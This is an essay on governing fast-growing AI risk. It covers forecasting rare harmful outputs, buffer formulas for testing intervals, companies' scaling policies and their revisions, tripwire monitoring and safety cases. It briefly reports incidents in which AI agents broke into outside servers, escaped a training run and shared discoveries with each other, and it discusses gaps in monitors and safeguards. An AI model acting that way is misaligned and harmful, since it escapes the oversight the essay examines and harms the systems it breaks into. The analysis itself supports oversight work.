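Prediction is easier when the model stays the same and only its use grows. A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but a popular model may produce it every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate such failures before release.

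They begin by estimating, for each test request, the probability that the model responds in a particular harmful way. This contains more information than a single response, because a request that the model refuses almost every time can still have a small chance of success. They then look at the most dangerous requests in the test. If p(n) is the highest probability one would expect among n requests, their method assumes that

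−ln p(n) = b × n^(−s)

where b and s are constants. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten most dangerous requests and extend it to larger numbers.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful response once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, where p is the worst request's probability of producing a harmful response. The worst of 10,000 requests should produce one about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could predict this increase without having observed any harmful responses.

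Many small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, mostly with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

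Some forecasts, however, missed by a lot. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny, but for a catastrophic failure, the difference between one in a billion and one in 300,000 matters a great deal.

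The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as during the test. This assumption will often be wrong, because attackers learn what works and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most 1,000-fold. They think the line could extend to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a million-fold increase. Von Foerster and his colleagues also extended a straight line on logarithmic scales, but by a much smaller factor.

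The total risk calculation treats responses as independent, but OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's success made success more likely for hundreds of others. A forecast based on agents working alone would have been far too low.

Newer methods try to avoid some of the extrapolation. OpenAI estimates how often a behaviour occurs by simulating real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this becomes imprecise for very rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure them with fewer samples. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, collect those responses, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each one. If the copy gives a harmful response one time in ten, and each such response is 100,000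 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is one in a million. This gives the rate for a given request, but an overseer still has to guess which requests people will make.

Developers can also try to make the model easier to forecast. The method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) randomly splits the training tasks into a small set and a much larger one that stands in for real use. It trains the model so that a forecast from the small set matches the worst result in the large one. The resulting model could still fail badly, so developers would also have to reduce the risk.

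## What can overseers do if they cannot predict the speed?

Overseers who cannot predict how fast a risk will grow can act long before it becomes dangerous, decide in advance what will make them stop, or try to slow the growth itself. AI companies have tried all three. These measures work best when stopping is automatic and causes little disruption, and worst when a company has to hold back its most valuable models while competitors carry on. Companies paused work several times in 2026, mostly by choice rather than because a written rule required it.

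### How early is early enough?

To work out how large a safety buffer a company needs, suppose that its tests are I months apart and new safeguards take R months to build. In the worst case, the risk reaches the trigger level, at which the company acts, just after a test. The company finds out I months later and has its safeguards R months after that, so the risk has I + R months to grow. With a doubling time of T, the lag formula gives

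trigger level = dangerous level / 2^((I+R)/T)

If R and I are both 3 months, the divisor is 1.7 for a doubling time of 8 months, 2.8 for 4 months and 4 for 3 months. A company that considered a 40-hour time horizon for hacking dangerous would have to act when the horizon reached 24, 14 or 10 hours, respectively.

The company still has to estimate T, but it can choose which mistake to risk. The table shows how high the risk would be when the safeguards are ready, with the dangerous level set to 1.

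| Company plans for | True T = 8 months | True T = 4 months | True T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 8 months | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| T = 4 months | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| T = 3 months | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If the company plans for 8 months and the true figure is 3, the risk becomes dangerous a little over two months after it passes the trigger, and the company spends almost four months without adequate safeguards. If it plans for 3 and the true figure is 8, the safeguards are ready at least ten months before anyone needs them. That wastes money and may block legitimate uses, but for a catastrophic risk it is usually the better mistake. A low trigger is also easier to measure. METR's tests, which were unreliable above 16 hours in May, could have detected a 10-hour horizon much more reliably than a 24-hour one.

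Three months is an optimistic value for R. Anthropic's security effort in the spring took roughly that long, but only because the company moved about 150 engineers to it. An automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons took from 19 February to 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, and finished almost three months ahead of schedule. If R is seven and a half months and T is four, the divisor rises from 2.8 to 6.2.

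A pessimistic choice of T does not protect against the other errors in the calculation. If harm begins at 20 hours rather than 40, that error alone uses up a divisor of two. The safeguards may also fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, such a safeguard stops about 93% of individual attempts, so even a high success rate per attempt can give weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

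### Testing by progress instead of by date

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. If progress sped up, the next test would come sooner, and nobody would have to forecast when. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

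Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A model's effective compute could grow fourfold between tests and by another factor of 1.5 during the next test before it used up the buffer. A later version of the policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, and evaluators have about two months to finish the next test. If progress is twice as fast, the fourfold increase takes 3.8 months, and evaluators have about one month. The buffer did not include time to build safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if they were not ready.

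Other companies chose different intervals. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In its own first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, OpenAI would have tested after 3.8 months and Google DeepMind after 9.8, unless its three-month rule applied first. All three approaches depend on danger rising fairly smoothly with effective compute. If an ability appears suddenly, a model could pass through the whole buffer between two tests.

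Anthropic did not fully keep to these numbers. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The delay hardly matters, since a risk that doubles every four months grows by less than 2% in three days. The second lapse is more serious because it left the company with only a rough idea of how much margin remained.

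In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. It said that quarterly tests had forced teams to prioritize frequency over quality, and that nobody could yet predict confidently how large a buffer should be. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had suggested that more dangerous models might need the opposite change, either more frequent tests or a larger buffer.

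Lengthening the interval by three months raises the divisor for T = 4 in the buffer formula from 2.8 to 4.8, a factor of 1.7. The change may still have been sensible, because a hurried test can understate a model's capability by a larger factor. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the model's measured time horizon more than tripled. A thorough test twice a year could therefore give an overseer more warning than a poor one every quarter.

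Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) schedules a public risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model just after that date, the first report to cover it could come about seven months later. A risk that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in that time. To prevent this, the policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but this works only if the company notices the increase.

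### The promise to pause

Of all the parts of the 2023 policy, the pause depended least on forecasting. If a company stops training and using a model until its safeguards are ready, the risk from that model does not grow in the meantime, and the buffer has to cover only the test interval. With I and T both at 3 months, the divisor falls from 4 to 2. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

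Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

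Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it must match them. Both conditions are hard to meet in a close race where competitors disclose little, so the promises may never apply. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

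Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic and argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. Both can be right, because Anthropic may have been unable to keep the promise and people may still have chosen where to work or what laws to support because of it. The 2023 text made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, and in consultation with governments. Ordinary commercial competition was also foreseeable then, and a promise that depended on what competitors did from the start would have misled fewer people.

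### Thresholds that move

A company can also keep a rule and change what triggers it. In 2023 Anthropic's policy required its next level of safeguards for any model that completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability did not call for those safeguards. From then on, reaching the threshold led only to more testing and faster preparation.

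Part of the threshold for automated AI research applies if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because AI is doing the research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It rewrote the policy two weeks later and revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. The April revision clarified that the overall rate of progress has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Under the July text, the threshold does not apply if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

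The July change makes some sense, because if overall progress is steady, safeguards face a steady rate of growth, whatever is causing it. But if the slowdown elsewhere ends, the acceleration it was offsetting will appear at once, and an overseer who had waited for overall progress to speed up would have missed the warning.

Revising a threshold while models are approaching it is suspicious, but a threshold written before anybody could measure the ability is partly a guess, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that its definitions would change. The revised policy can still be triggered. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy. By then, METR had found that progress inside the company was about twice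 as fast as before. An outside body with the power to approve changes would make it easier to tell whether a company is revising a threshold because it has learned more or because it wants to avoid triggering it. Anthropic's own board approves changes to its policy, in consultation with a trust that oversees the company's mission.

### Stopping within the hour

Buffers measured in months don't help once agents are breaking into a server. For incidents this fast, overseers can set a tripwire, which means deciding in advance what observation will trigger what response. They then don't have to estimate a growth rate during the incident.

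OpenAI says that one of the changes it made after the July attack was to set time limits for responding to alerts. Its monitors check models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

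If everything works, about an hour passes between detection and pause, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. With a one-hour lag, even an intrusion that doubled every hour would only double before staff acted.

The new rule would also require staff to have a reason to let an evaluation continue after an alert. On 27 June the on-call staff let one continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. They had traced the alert to an evaluation designed to make agents hack, and even under the new rule, a responder might treat that as an innocent explanation and record the alert as false. But the scanning was real, so a strict reading of the rule would require a pause. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must refer to others and who may approve a restart, which could settle such cases in advance.

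OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but this is its own reconstruction, made with hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many harmless runs the system would have flagged in the same weeks, and that number matters because a monitor that paged staff about every run would also have caught the attack. Even a day's notice might not have protected everyone, because agents had already run code in a customer's workload on Modal, a cloud platform, about 56 hours before their first command on a Hugging Face machine.

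The main drawback of this approach is false alarms. Suppose the monitors page staff 20 times a week and staff can prove 18 of the alerts false in time. The other two each force a pause, so the company stops something about 100 times a year. Under the stopping rule, these pauses can still be worthwhile if a missed case would be bad enough, just as hospitals accept over-triage. They are harder to sustain if each one halts a large training run. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that stop evaluations by type of task or agent, which would make a mistaken pause much less disruptive.

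Anthropic has automated the decision to stop a task in cases where stopping does little harm. It built a classifier for its hacking evaluations that detects attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm loses one task out of thousands, so there is little reason to wait for a reviewer. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not answer.

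A tripwire can miss dangers its writers did not have in mind. Anthropic's security effort in April overlooked tests run by outside partners, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents, not research. Overseers can partly solve this by defining the tripwire by its result. A tripwire that triggers whenever a test machine reaches the internet covers routes nobody has discovered yet, unlike a rule about one known weakness. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model try to break out under close supervision before an evaluation begins, and to confirm that the tasks can be solved. Confirming this could have helped at OpenAI, where agents mostly used their message board to discuss tasks that no model had solved.

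### Safety cases and outside evaluators

For slower risks, overseers can require a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before training or deployment continues. The company then has to wait until it has evidence of safety. Otherwise, it may proceed until somebody finds evidence of danger, which may come too late when growth is fast.

Safety cases do not entirely avoid the problem of speed. Under Anthropic's July policy, an early case against sabotage may rest heavily on what models cannot do. That argument fails once models gain those abilities. If a model has a quarter of the ability it would need to cause serious harm, the argument lasts eight months if ability doubles every four months, and six if it doubles every three. A case that rests on containment or monitoring may last longer, but only if those measures work against more capable models.

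Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make strong safety arguments, preferably judged by third parties, but says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone. It also points out that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument. A developer that writes and approves its own argument has an incentive to judge it leniently.

Outside evaluators working inside companies could judge such cases and notice changes between reports. So far their visits have been short. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, about 6% of a year, so an incident lasting a few hours would most likely have happened while he was away. Permanent evaluators with access to live alerts would greatly shorten the test interval, but they would also need the authority to stop something, or a direct line to someone who has it.

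Anthropic's July policy doesn't go that far. It requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the company has removed information important to judging the risk. It then asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on companies like it for income. That is sensible, but an evaluator who needs continued access may still soften a criticism, as METR has acknowledged about its own drafting.

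### Slowing everyone down

The remaining option is to lengthen the doubling time, T. Doubling T has the same effect on the lag formula as halving the response lag, and it helps even if nobody knows the true value of either. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed the letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said the aim was to give everyone "more time and breathing room" to solve such problems before building much more capable systems.

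A slowdown helps only if work on safeguards continues at its old speed. If companies use their newest models to build safeguards, holding those models back could also lengthen R. If R and the test interval grew as much as T, the buffer would have to be as large as before. Companies would therefore gain most by slowing the growth of capabilities while maintaining or increasing the staff and computing power they devote to safety.

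Competition is the obvious obstacle to a slowdown. Anthropic distinguishes between a company choosing safety over speed in its own work and a slowdown across the field, which it says needs an arrangement that others can verify. Investors quoted by Platformer suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position, and some worry about the effect on open models. A slowdown could well benefit the current leaders, but it might still reduce the risk. Platformer's columnist, who supports a slowdown, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

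By the end of November, the most concrete step was Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, meant to let safety and security keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reporting on an essay by Amodei). A pause on general release limits what customers can do with a new model, but does not by itself limit what happens during internal tests. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

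### Do companies keep such rules under pressure?

Companies have shown that they will accept real disruption to their work. In August Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At the end of the month, some of those environments still needed human review. That month OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

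However, most of these pauses are weak evidence about rules, because no published threshold required Anthropic's February rollback, its April freeze or its August pauses. The August pauses also followed embarrassing disclosures, when public pressure favoured caution. OpenAI's pause is better evidence, because its framework ties safeguards to risk levels and the company had just said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level for hacking.

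Anthropic did keep one smaller promise. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Writing a report is much easier than holding back a model, so this is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause. It withdrew that promise before it had to decide whether to keep it and fall behind.

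The closest thing to a test of OpenAI's 30-minute rule was the escape of 20 September, less than four weeks after the company published the rule. By California's account, the training run continued for two hours after detection. If that account is accurate and the alert was severe enough to page staff, they took about four times as long as the rule allows, unless they received the page late or the rule did not yet cover that run. OpenAI could settle this by publishing, for each severe alert, when it paged staff, when they reached a decision and whether they paused the activity.
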